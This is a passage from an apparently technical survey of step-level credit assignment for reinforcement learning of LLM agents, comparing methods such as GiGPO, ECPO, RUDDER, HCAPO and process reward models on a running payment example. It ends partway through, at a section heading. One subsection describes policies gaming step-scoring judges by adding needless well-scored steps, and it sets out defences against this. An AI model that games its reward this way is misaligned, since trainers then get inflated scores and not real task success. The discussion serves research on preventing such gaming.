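| | Step 1: outdated ledger | Step 2: format | Step 3: skip check | Step 4: submit |
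|---|---|---|---|---|
| True advantage | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| SALT | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| GiGPO, local credit only | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| GiGPO, total | −1.8 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −0.9 |

SALT gives opening the wrong ledger the right credit, −0.4, because it averages the −0.9 from the failure with the +0.1 from the attempt that succeeded thanks to the check. Formatting also gets −0.4, since SALT compares it with the task's average of 0.9 rather than the 0.5 that the agent could expect after opening the wrong ledger. GiGPO compares with the 0.5, so the skipped check gets exactly the right local credit, −0.5. But formatting gets −0.5 too, as it did with an exact critic and $\lambda=1$. The submission gets no local credit because the agent didn't submit a wrong order in any other attempt.

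All these numbers hold only if the observation before the check shows the ledger's age. GiGPO needs a rule for deciding when two states are the same, as *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes. Suppose the rule compares only what is on the screen, and the screen shows a formatted order without the age of its source. All ten attempts then fall into one group with an average of 0.9. Skipping the check gets a local credit of +0.1 when the payment succeeds, which happens four times in five, and −0.9 when it fails, for an average of −0.1 instead of −0.5.

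The gradient is still correct on average, because 0.9 is just another baseline. But the hidden information adds noise, so the trainer needs about twice as many episodes.

Stricter matching keeps different situations apart but finds fewer matches. SALT compares the three most recent actions and observations, which would include the ledger here. It can't adjust the credit of an action that appears in only one attempt. *Back to the Definition* (2026) addresses this limitation by passing value estimates along a graph of the states.

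### Lucky results in small groups

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* that GiGPO gives too much weight to its local comparisons. In their main example, eight attempts reach the same ALFWorld state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The other takes action B and also succeeds. After scaling, B gets a local credit of +0.38 while the seven uses of A average −0.05, even though one success is poor evidence that B is better.

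Groups with this kind of imbalance became more common during training, rising from 9% to 28% of anchor states. As the policy improves, it takes its preferred action more often and rarely tries the others. GiGPO's average reward also fluctuated late in training, which Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute to these groups.

The problem is mostly noise, though they call it a bias. If B really works half the time, a failure is just as likely and would earn it −1.73 here, so its average credit is negative, as it should be. The harm comes from updating the policy after every batch, because one lucky result can shift it before any unlucky results offset that one.

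Their correction, ECPO, averages the returns of each action at an anchor state and then pulls the averages of rarely tried actions towards the average for the state. If the agent took action $u$ in $n$ visits with average return $\bar Z_u$, and the average over all visits is $\bar Z$, the corrected estimate is

$$\tilde Z_u=\frac{n\bar Z_u+\kappa \bar Z}{n+\kappa}, \qquad \kappa=2.$$

ECPO subtracts $\bar Z$ and divides by the standard deviation of the corrected estimates. It then multiplies the result by a reliability weight, which is roughly the share of the variation in returns that the choice of action explains.

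In the example, the first correction lowers B's estimate from 1 to 0.92, against 0.875 for the state as a whole. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies the small remaining difference to +1.34, which is more than GiGPO gave it. The reliability weight solves the problem. The choice between A and B explains only 2% of the variation in returns, so B's final local credit is about +0.03. (The experiments also set a reliability floor of 0.5 for some states, which could change this figure.)

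With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ECPO raised the success rate from GiGPO's 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop. With 7 billion parameters, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.3 points. Each of ECPO's components alone added about two points on ALFWorld. Collecting ten attempts per task raised GiGPO's score to 90.6%, still below ECPO's score with eight.

Averaging by action makes accurate matching more important. Suppose the agent remembers which ledger it opened, but the matching rule ignores this difference. Running the check then gets +0.1 after either ledger, and skipping it gets −0.1. The gradient towards checking is 0.05 instead of 0.25 after the outdated ledger, and 0.05 instead of 0 after the current one. The agent learns to check slightly more often after either ledger, when it should learn to check more often only after the outdated one.

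### Deciding how far to trust local credit

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, derive the reliability weight mathematically. They ask which multiple of the local credit comes closest on average to the true advantage, measured by squared error, and find

$$w(s)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\operatorname{Var}[Z\mid s]}.$$

The numerator is the variation in returns due to the choice of action, and the denominator is all the variation from that state onwards. The motivating example is a WebShop task in which two attempts both click the correct flavour of a snack. One finishes in 8 steps, while the other visits more pages and finishes in 23. Because of discounting, GiGPO gives the same correct click +3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one. AdaStep gives it +1.07 and +0.35.

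In the payment example, if the ledger's age is visible and there are enough attempts to measure the variances, the weights are 4/9 for the choice of ledger, 0 for formatting and 1 for the check after the outdated ledger. The local credits in the failed payment become −0.4, 0, −0.5 and 0, which equal the true advantages. They match because every failure in the example involves the outdated ledger. In the attempt that succeeded because of the check, opening that ledger still gets +0.04, although its true advantage is −0.4.

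AdaStep's success rate was 0.5 to 9.4 points higher than GiGPO's on all three benchmarks with all three models that Wang, Wu and colleagues tried. But its formula needs at least two results for each action. When an action appears only once, AdaStep leaves GiGPO's credit unchanged, so the lucky action B would keep its +0.38. When the researchers removed local credit from all the groups whose weight they couldn't estimate, success fell from 97.6% to 92.2% on ALFWorld and from 82.4% to 80.1% on WebShop. This suggests that small groups contain useful information as well as lucky results, and that the criticism behind ECPO doesn't justify discarding them.

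GACA, the method in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), decides how much to trust local credit without using returns at all. It measures how improbable the text of each step was under the policy and divides by the average for the episode to get a score $c_t$. The credit is then

$$(1-\lambda_t)A^E+\lambda_t A^S, \qquad \lambda_t=\min(0.5+0.25\,c_t,\;1).$$

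The rationale is that improbable text often marks a point where the agent was choosing between different actions, which is where a local comparison is most informative. On ALFWorld, GACA reached 96.9%, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mixture and 88.5% when the researchers shuffled the scores among the steps of each episode. The shuffled version did worse than fixed mixtures, so the 3.8-point lead over the best fixed mixture is the fairer measure of the benefit. That lead amounts to about five of the 128 test tasks and comes from one trained model, saved when it scored highest on those same tasks. Surprise is also an imperfect guide to importance, since an agent can phrase a harmless formatting step unusually.

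### Branching only where it is likely to matter

ProVer, the method of Jung and colleagues, uses branches, but at only two points in an episode. It applies to tasks where the agent succeeds sometimes but less than half the time.

A language model acting as judge reads one successful attempt, searches the failed attempts at the same task for recurring difficulties, and proposes a segment of up to four steps that may have decided the outcome. The trainer restores the states just before and just after the segment and runs eight branches from each. If the branches that start after the segment succeed more often, the trainer adds the difference in success rate to the GRPO credit of every token in the segment. Otherwise it leaves the credit unchanged. The judge's proposals determine which segments are tested but are never used as rewards, so a wrong proposal mostly wastes sixteen branches.

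The table gives the average success rate over ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer has branches | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| GiGPO | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| SPO-chain, which branches at fixed intervals | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| CriticSearch, which uses a judge's scores directly as credit | 54.3 | 62.3 |
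| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

With randomly chosen segments, the larger model averaged 59.7, no better than with GRPO, so the extra attempts helped only when the segment was chosen well. ProVer generated 2% to 17% more text than GRPO, but each training step on the search questions took 62% longer.

However, keeping only positive differences can reward segments that contribute nothing. Suppose the agent has an even chance of success both before and after a segment. With eight branches at each point, the difference comes out positive 40% of the time by chance. Because the trainer discards negative differences, the useless segment earns an average bonus of 0.10. ProVer also gives no extra penalty to mistakes. It would skip the payment task because the agent already succeeds 90% of the time.

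### What branching requires

Comparing branches is fair only if the trainer can restore everything that affects the result, which is one of Zhang's conditions for a meaningful rerun. Text is easy to restore and a simulated shop is manageable, but a trainer can't undo a sent email or a bank transfer. Restoring a simulator also takes time. In Jung and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments, a tree-branching method generated a third less text than GRPO but took twice as long per training step, probably because it had to restore states and run branches one after another.

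Replays are noisy even when the restoration is perfect. If the chance of success stays at 50% through 64 harmless steps, and nine branches are run at each, there is about a 60% chance that at least one step shows a drop of 5/9 or more, which is bigger than the drop caused by skipping the check. In training, these errors cancel over many episodes. An investigator with a single failed episode would blame a harmless step, unless they tested the suspicious drop again with new branches. Reducing the standard deviation of a difference to 0.05 takes about 200 branches at each point. If a website changes between one set of branches and the next, even 200 branches won't help, because the change will look like an effect of the step.

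Every branch also needs a verdict. In all the experiments above, software could produce the verdict immediately, such as by comparing an answer with a known one or checking the final state of a simulator. If an auditor needed half an hour per verdict, VinePPO's 576 branches for one 64-step episode would take 288 hours, and ProVer's 16 branches would take 8 hours.

When the verdict depends on what happens over the following months, auditing can't supply one for an action the agent didn't take. A company can file only one tax return for the year, so the tax office will never rule on the return the agent would have filed if it had chosen differently at step 3. An expert could read that alternative return and estimate how the tax office would respond, but the credit would then depend on the expert's prediction. GiGPO and SALT use only the verdicts of finished episodes, so they can be applied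 once those verdicts arrive. However, they require several attempts at the same task from the same starting point, and once a company has paid its supplier, the agent can't attempt the same payment again.

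## Dividing the verdict after the episode has ended

A company that has already paid its supplier can't repeat the payment, but it still has the transcript, the verdict and the records of earlier episodes. A trainer can use them to track how a forecast of the verdict changed from step to step, calculate how much more probable each action looks once the result is known, or have a person or a model score the steps. None of these methods requires restoring a state or rerunning the agent from the middle of an episode. Without further assumptions, however, the resulting credits are predictions or opinions, not measurements of an action's effect.

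### Changes in a forecast

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, treat credit assignment as a prediction problem. A sequence model goes through finished episodes and learns to predict the verdict after every step. The credit for a step is the change in that prediction. If $\hat G_t$ is the prediction after step $t$ and $\hat G_0=0$, the training loss and the credits are

$$(\hat G_T-R)^2+\frac{\eta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat G_t-R)^2, \qquad c_t=\hat G_t-\hat G_{t-1},$$

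where $\eta$ sets how much the early predictions count.

In the failed payment, exact predictions after the four steps are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The credits are therefore +0.5, 0, −0.5 and 0, which add up to the verdict of 0. Opening the outdated ledger receives +0.5, but opening the current one would have received +1. The true advantages of these two actions, −0.4 and +0.1, also differ by 0.5, because the first step's credit is its true advantage plus the starting value of 0.9.

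After the agent opens the outdated ledger, the later credits average zero, because the check is equally likely to add 0.5 or subtract it. A trainer can therefore learn the effect of opening the ledger from that step's own credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a division of the reward optimal if the later credits average zero after every step. They prove that a division is optimal exactly when each step's expected credit is the difference between consecutive action values.

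An exact critic would give the same credits as RUDDER, apart from the starting value, but RUDDER's predictor learns differently. A critic that bootstraps passes the verdict back one step at a time, while each of RUDDER's training examples includes both the first step and the verdict. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that RUDDER learned exponentially faster than TD(λ) on artificial tasks with delayed rewards. It also improved PPO's scores on Atari games, most where rewards came late.

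The predictor can still credit the wrong step. If the last screen shows which bank account received the money, the predictor can infer the verdict from that screen alone, without learning that the ledger mattered, and the submission gets all the credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. RUDDER counters it by feeding the predictor the changes between states instead of the states themselves, so that it has to retain information from earlier steps. The second term of the loss also helps, because it penalises the predictor for detecting the outcome late.

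Even a perfect forecast can fall at a harmless step. If the formatting screen reveals that the supplier's bank rejects a third of all orders, the forecast drops there whichever layout the agent chose. This does no harm on average in training, because every layout gets the same drop, but an investigator might wrongly suspect the formatting. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes RUDDER's division of credit as a learned statistical solution that approximates causal structure without identifying it.

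### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Trainers often add rewards for progress, and these can backfire. Suppose the agent earns 0.1 every time it runs the check. Eleven checks then earn more than a successful payment, so the agent may keep checking and never submit.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace well-known bugs of this sort to rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form starts from a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, any number attached to a state, and rewards the change in it:

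$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps. The intermediate potentials cancel, as the intermediate values do when the advantages are added up, so only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1)=-\Phi(s_1),$$

provided the potential is zero once the episode is over. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's average total shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. For example, let the potential be 0.5 once the agent has run the check, with no discounting. The first check earns 0.5, further checks earn nothing, and the end of the episode takes the 0.5 back.

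*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other addition to the reward, except one that only rescales it, can make a worse policy optimal unless the trainer knows more about the environment.

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy, but it doesn't identify which steps were responsible for the outcome, since it holds for any potential, even one based on the supplier's name. The most informative potential is the value function. With $\Phi=V$, each step's shaped reward is its temporal-difference error, which in the payment example equals the true advantage. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that shaping leaves the original reward at the end of the episode, so learning can remain exponentially slow. That criticism is fair for a potential fixed in advance, but not for one that equals the current policy's values. Estimating those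 values, however, involves all the difficulties of training a critic.

RUDDER has a similar guarantee because its credits leave each episode's total unchanged, but both guarantees cover only totals. A predictor stuck at 0.9 gives the check zero credit in every episode, so training on each step's own credit alone has the same bias as using a stuck critic with $\lambda=0$.

### TRACE: how predictable is the right answer?

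*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that search the web, without training a predictor. The trainer already has the correct answer, and after each tool call a frozen copy of the starting model computes the probability of that answer given the transcript so far. If a page contains useful evidence, that probability should rise.

Let $d_k$ be the remaining gap after $k$ tool calls, meaning the negative log-probability of the correct answer, averaged over its tokens, plus 0.1. The value of the transcript and the credit for the next call are

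$$V_k=\log\frac{d_0}{d_k},\qquad \delta_k=V_{k+1}-V_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

The logarithm measures the share of the gap that a call closes. Going from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 0.69, while going from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02, although both reduce the gap by 0.1.

A search may only list a promising link, and the evidence appears when the agent opens it. Tao and colleagues therefore give each call a weighted average of its own $\delta$ and the next two, with weights of about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. They add a share of the episode's GRPO advantage to the last few calls, multiply the result by 0.2, and add it to the usual GRPO advantage.

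They trained two models on synthetic questions that required evidence from several documents, with eight attempts per question and up to 60 tool calls per attempt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with a fixed collection of documents. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that computes its probability ratios over whole sequences.

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
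|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 36.4 |
| GSPO | 29.7 | 39.7 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 33.0 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 42.6 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning in general. TRACE scored about six points higher than GRPO at both model sizes, but only three points higher than GSPO with the larger model. GiGPO did worse than GRPO, perhaps because long searches seldom return to exactly the same state. Averaged over this benchmark and three that use the live web, TRACE beat GRPO by 4.5 and 5.6 points at the two sizes.

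The smaller model's score depended on how credit was calculated. It was 32.4 instead of 35.5 when credit used raw changes in log-probability, and it fell to 28.9, below GRPO's score, with the longest look-ahead that Tao and colleagues tried. These comparisons rest on single training runs, so small differences may be noise.

The $\delta$ credits add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, so an agent can't raise their total by repeating useless searches. But this isn't strictly potential-based shaping, because the potential doesn't return to zero at the end. An agent that finds the evidence and then answers wrongly keeps its credit for finding it. This is deliberate, because GRPO unfairly penalises useful searches in failed attempts, but it means the verdict has to keep most of the weight.

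TRACE's credit is a prediction by the frozen model, and an answer may be easier or harder for that model to infer than for the agent. The method also requires a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that the method would apply directly to a software change spread over several files. An auditor who says only that a payment went wrong doesn't supply a short, known answer either.

### Hindsight probabilities

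Another way to judge an action is to look at successful episodes and see whether the action is more common there than usual. Harutyunyan and colleagues developed this idea in 2019 as *hindsight credit assignment*. Write $G$ for success and $h(a\mid s,G)$ for the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that the episode succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

$$h(a\mid s,G)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,P(G\mid s,a)}{P(G\mid s)}.$$

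For a verdict of 0 or 1, the chance of success is the average verdict, so $P(G\mid s,a)=Q(s,a)$ and $P(G\mid s)=V(s)$. Rearranging gives

$$Q(s,a)=V(s)\,\frac{h(a\mid s,G)}{\pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad A(s,a)=V(s)\left(\frac{h(a\mid s,G)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

After the outdated ledger, the agent runs the check half the time. It ran the check in every episode that succeeded from there, so conditioning on success raises the probability from 0.5 to 1, a ratio of 2. Multiplying the state's value by this ratio gives the correct action value, $0.5\times2=1$. The agent never skipped the check in those successful episodes, so skipping it has a value of 0. Formatting has probability 1 whether or not we condition on success, so its ratio is 1 and its advantage is zero.

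The formula is exact for averages, but it gives a causal effect only if the state includes everything that influenced both the agent's choice and the result. In Zhang's example of two payment routes, a hidden setting guides the agent to the right route, and every payment succeeds. Knowing the result then doesn't change the probability that the agent chose either route, so both routes get zero advantage, although one is better on average.

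### HCAPO asks the model itself

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents HCAPO, a method that approximates hindsight probabilities by adding the successful outcome to the prompt. The approximation is needed because nobody has a table of these probabilities for everything a language model might write.

1. The trainer puts the outcome in the context of each past step and has the model compute the probability of the action it actually took. The model writes nothing new.
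2. The average log-probability per token gives a *hindsight score*, which doesn't automatically fall as actions get longer.
3. The trainer divides each score by the average score over the steps of the same episode and clips extreme ratios.
4. It multiplies the ratio by the discounted verdict, normalises the result across the group and adds it to the GRPO advantage.
5. In successful episodes, it replaces any negative hindsight credit with zero. Tan and colleagues call this a "do-no-harm" mask.

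The third step departs from the formula, which divides by the action's ordinary probability. Tan and colleagues correctly argue that this probability is an average of hindsight probabilities over all possible outcomes, but they average over the steps of one episode, which gives a different quantity. The table shows the result for the payment that succeeded because the check caught the outdated ledger, assuming perfect hindsight probabilities and no clipping.

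| | Step 1: outdated ledger | Step 2: format | Step 3: run check | Step 4: submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability given success | 0.11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct ratio | 0.56 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| HCAPO's ratio | 0.14 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

HCAPO correctly gives negative credit to opening the outdated ledger, but it gives formatting as much credit as the check that saved the payment. The mask then removes the negative credit because the episode succeeded. This leaves opening the ledger with the positive GRPO advantage, which is the error that step-level credit should correct.

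Multiplying by the verdict causes two further problems. In a failed episode the verdict is 0, so the product is zero at every step, whatever the hindsight scores are. HCAPO therefore can't single out the ledger or the missing check in the failed payment. In a successful episode, the product counts an action's benefit twice, once in the ratio and once in the verdict. Running the check would get $2\times1=2$ even with the correct ratio, although its value is 1. The original formula avoids this by averaging over all episodes from the state, including those where the agent did something else.

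With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO still beat GRPO by 13.8 points on ALFWorld and 7.7 on WebShop, although GiGPO's gains in the same set-up were nearly as large. Agents trained with HCAPO also finished WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. The extra scoring took 8.3% of training time.

Tan and colleagues interpret the shorter episodes as evidence that the method identifies redundant actions, which they define as those with a hindsight score of 0.9 or less. A low score may instead mean that several actions were equally good. For example, after the current ledger, running and skipping the check each have a probability of 0.5 given success, and neither does any harm. HCAPO's scores are best understood as the model's estimate of how well each action fits the outcome. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate depends on the model's reasoning ability and that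 prompts containing the outcome differ from its usual prompts.

### Restoring the ordinary probability

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) restores the missing denominator by scoring each action twice, with and without the final observation in the context, and taking the ratio. It then divides each ratio by the episode's average, multiplies by the discounted verdict, and compares the results among visits to the same state, as GiGPO does. With exact probabilities, the four steps of the rescued payment would get weights of 0.49, 0.88, 1.76 and 0.88, so the check would now get the largest weight.

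In an ablation on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO scored 73.8, weighting by hindsight scores alone gave 75.8, and the full ratio gave 79.4. This supports the correction, but the 79.4 varied by about 2.7 points between training runs. RELACE keeps the do-no-harm mask, and Chakrabarti and Indurthi note that it still gets a hindsight return of zero from every failed episode. They accurately describe the weights as "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution".

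### GraphHCA needs no extra scoring

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid hindsight prompts altogether. If each action leads to a definite next state $s'$, the chance of success after the action is the chance of success from $s'$, so the ratio simplifies to

$$\frac{h(a\mid s,G)}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(G\mid s,a)}{P(G\mid s)}=\frac{V(s')}{V(s)}.$$

The logarithm of this ratio is $\log V(s')-\log V(s)$, the change in a forecast on a logarithmic scale. Hindsight credit and forecast-based credit are therefore nearly the same when the environment adds no randomness.

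GraphHCA estimates the values by merging all attempts at a task into one graph, in which identical states share a node. Successful endings have a value of 1 and failed ones 0. The value of every other state is 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it, weighted by how often the agent moved to each. The factor of 0.95 favours shorter routes and ensures a unique solution even if the agent revisited states. The trainer takes logarithms, with a floor of 0.01 to avoid $\log 0$, standardises the credits among all steps leaving the same state and adds them to the GRPO advantage.

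Of the ten payments used for GiGPO, eight use a current ledger and two use an outdated one, and one of those two fails. If the transcript shows which ledger the agent opened, GraphHCA's local credits in the failed payment are −2, 0, −1 and 0, which penalize both errors but not the harmless steps. In the payment rescued by the check, opening the outdated ledger also gets −2. Adding the GRPO advantage of +0.33 leaves −1.67, so the trainer discourages that choice even though the payment succeeded. GiGPO can't discourage it after a single lucky success, because it scores the step by that episode's own verdict.

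The signs of these credits are more meaningful than their sizes. Opening the outdated ledger has a smaller true advantage in magnitude than skipping the check, but standardising gives it twice the penalty because the agent does it less often. With only two possible next states, the logarithm doesn't affect the standardised credits. If the bank loses a correct order, the assumption of a definite next state fails, and the submission can be penalised for bad luck. GraphHCA estimates its values from a few attempts, so the credits are predictions. They approximate the effects of actions only if the graph merges states that are truly alike.

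The next table compares each of the three hindsight methods with the baselines from its own paper. All figures are success rates in percent with a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | ALFWorld: GRPO | GiGPO | New method | WebShop: GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| GraphHCA | 73.4 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| RELACE | 83.3 | 94.3 | 97.7 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 82.3 |

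GRPO's score on ALFWorld varies by ten points between the papers, more than the three methods differ from one another, so the results don't establish which method is best. All three beat GiGPO, by margins of 0.4 to 3.9 points, much smaller than the gains over GRPO that their papers emphasise.

GraphHCA takes the least computing time, with its calculations adding 0.14 seconds per training iteration, compared with about ten seconds for HCAPO's scoring. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the average over next states with the best next state, the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%. An agent may have found a quick route from a state once without usually succeeding from there.

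### Judges that score single steps

A *process reward model* is a model trained to score individual steps, originally those in solutions to mathematics problems. Its training labels determine what its scores mean. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used labels from people who marked individual steps as right or wrong, so its model predicts a human opinion. Other researchers label a step by how often fresh continuations from it reach the correct answer, so their model predicts the value of the state after the step. To get the step's credit, the trainer still has to subtract the value of the state before it.

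Lightman and colleagues used their model to choose among many finished solutions to each problem. It picked a correct one for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on final answers. But choosing among finished solutions is easier than training on the scores, because the solutions don't change in response to the judge.

Researchers have since built such models for agents, for example from annotated web sessions. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites evidence that trained process reward models do worse than prompted language models on material unlike their training data. Its method therefore gets step scores from a general-purpose decision model without further training and adds them to the advantage. These scores are judgments, and their quality depends on the information available to the judge. A judge that sees only the payment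 transcript has no basis for penalizing the outdated ledger.

SWEET-RL, which Zhou, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives the judge more information than the agent. In its test tasks, an agent works with a simulated human partner over several turns to write a program or design a web page. During training, the judge, a critic model, has access to the reference solution, which the agent never sees. The critic learns from pairs of episodes to give the better one a higher total score. Its scores for single turns then determine which of several candidate replies the agent is trained to prefer. SWEET-RL's success rates were about six percentage points higher than those of other multi-turn training methods.

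For the payment, this would be like giving the critic a record of which ledger is current, so that it could flag the problem at step 1 instead of after the verdict. The critic's scores are predictions, but comparing totals doesn't determine how the critic divides a total among the turns, because many divisions give the same sum. The division depends on what the critic generalises from other episodes.

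### Combining step scores with the verdict

Software can check some turns directly, for instance by testing whether the retrieved text contains the correct answer. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design*, reward search agents for passing such checks. They also test scores from a language model that follows a rubric. Adding turn-level rewards to the final reward made training more stable and the agents more accurate than using the final reward alone. A turn can pass a software check without helping, because the agent may retrieve the right passage and then ignore it.

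In *DRACO* (2026), a language model judge rates the whole episode against a list of criteria and cites the steps that support each rating. The trainer uses the citations to set how much of the episode's advantage each step gets, with weights that are never negative. In the failed payment, the judge could move the penalty from formatting to the ledger and the missing check. In the rescued payment, it could reduce the credit for opening the outdated ledger but not penalize that step. This prevents a mistaken judge from penalizing good steps in a successful episode, but it also means that mistakes in such an episode are never penalized.

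A judge that penalises particular steps may choose the wrong ones. In *My FAULT* (2026), the most heavily penalised step matched a separate judge's choice in 82 of 300 failed episodes. Jung and colleagues test such choices with branches, so they have an estimate of a step's effect rather than only a judge's opinion.

### When the policy learns to please the judge

Adding up step scores rewards the policy for taking more well-scored steps. Suppose a judge gives each sensible step 0.9. Ten unnecessary formatting steps then add 9 to the total, while a successful payment adds only 1. The agent doesn't have to deceive the judge, since each of those steps may be flawless.

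Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, identify the sum as the main reason why policies exploit process reward models. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum of future scores with their minimum:

$$Z_t^{\text{sum}}=\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad Z_t^{\min}=\min_{k\ge t}\, r_k.$$

Suppose a well-informed judge scores the failed payment as follows.

| | Step 1: outdated ledger | Step 2: format | Step 3: skip check | Step 4: submit |
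|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Sum from here on | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Minimum from here on | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Extra formatting would raise the sum of the step scores but not the minimum. In experiments on mathematics with three models, training with the sum collapsed almost at once. With the minimum, models trained on step scores did about as well as those trained on checked answers and needed only 30% as many training steps. The best model was trained on step scores plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems.

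The minimum suits a proof, where one wrong step can invalidate everything that follows, better than it suits an agent, which can repair its mistakes. If the agent runs the check and the judge gives that step 0.9, step 3 gets 0.9 instead of 0.3, so the agent still learns to check. But the minimum from step 1 stays at 0.2 even though the supplier gets the money. The rule also rewards the policy for giving the judge fewer steps to score, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

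If the judge rates the agent's situation instead of its latest step, potential-based shaping is another defence. The trainer can reward changes in the rating and set the rating to zero when the episode ends. Ten unnecessary formatting steps then earn nothing, and an agent that persuades the judge to raise the rating halfway through loses the same amount at the end.

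## How accurately the responsible steps are found

A training method is accurate if it gives credit to the actions that changed the outcome, which researchers can test against reruns or against someone's reading of the episode. A person or model reading the log of a failure is accurate if they name the same step as an annotator. The second task is narrower because the log reader picks one step from an episode known to have failed, while a training method has to score every step of every episode, successful or not.

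### Critics compared with real continuations

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested credit against reruns in teams of language models that read a shared transcript and add messages to it. Each message counts as one step. At a chosen point, the paper's method, C3, draws several alternative messages from the same model and finishes the run several times from each. A message's credit is its average verdict minus the average for the other messages. C3 therefore combines VinePPO's branching with RLOO's baseline. The credit is correct on average only if the transcript records everything that affects the rest of the run, or if the trainer resamples the unrecorded part each time.

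The main test used two models, one to plan the solution to a mathematics problem and one to carry it out. As a reference, Chen, Sun and colleagues ran 16 fresh continuations from each alternative message and ranked the messages by the average verdict on their continuations. C3's ranking from four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference. A ranking from a second set of 16 continuations reached only 0.73, so C3 was close to the best score the reference allows. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29, and it remained below C3 even when trained on two or four times as many runs. This agrees with what Kazemnejad and colleagues found for critics in single solutions, although the critic needs no new continuations to score a message.

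The correlation measures how well a method ranks alternative messages at one point, not how well it identifies which point in the run mattered most. In the payment example, C3 with four continuations from each ledger would rank the current ledger above the outdated one 94% of the time. The two tie only when all four continuations from the outdated ledger run the check. But C3 can compare only the actions it draws, and 41% of the time four draws from the policy all open the current ledger, leaving no outdated one to compare. After the outdated ledger is opened, C3 would also give two equally good layouts different averages 73% of the time.

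The size of this noise is easy to derive. Suppose there are $n$ alternatives with $c$ continuations each, and verdicts from a given alternative have variance $\sigma^2$. The average for the message itself has variance $\sigma^2/c$, and the average for the others has variance $\sigma^2/(c(n-1))$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A)=\frac{\sigma^2}{c}+\frac{\sigma^2}{c(n-1)}=\frac{\sigma^2}{c}\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}.$$

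The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. In six teams that wrote 2 to 10 messages, the observed noise was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted noise.

The rankings became much less repeatable in longer chains of agents. Chen, Sun and colleagues split the continuations from the opening message into two halves and compared the rankings from each half. The correlation was 0.64 for the team of two, 0.15 for a chain of five and 0.01 for a chain of ten. The noise variance only doubled between the shortest and the longest chain, but the variance due to real differences between the messages fell from 0.077 to 0.003. The opening message of the ten-agent chain hardly affected the result, so there was little to rank. By these figures, two estimates would each need about 65 continuations per message before their rankings correlated at 0.5. A low correlation can therefore mean that the method is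 poor or that the step doesn't matter, and a trainer has to estimate the real differences separately to tell which.

Deleting a message instead of replacing it introduces an error, because the agents downstream then read something they would never normally receive. Chen, Sun and colleagues prove that more reruns don't remove this error. It is the same for every alternative at a given point, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it differs between points and can distort a comparison of steps.

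### FAULT and its judge

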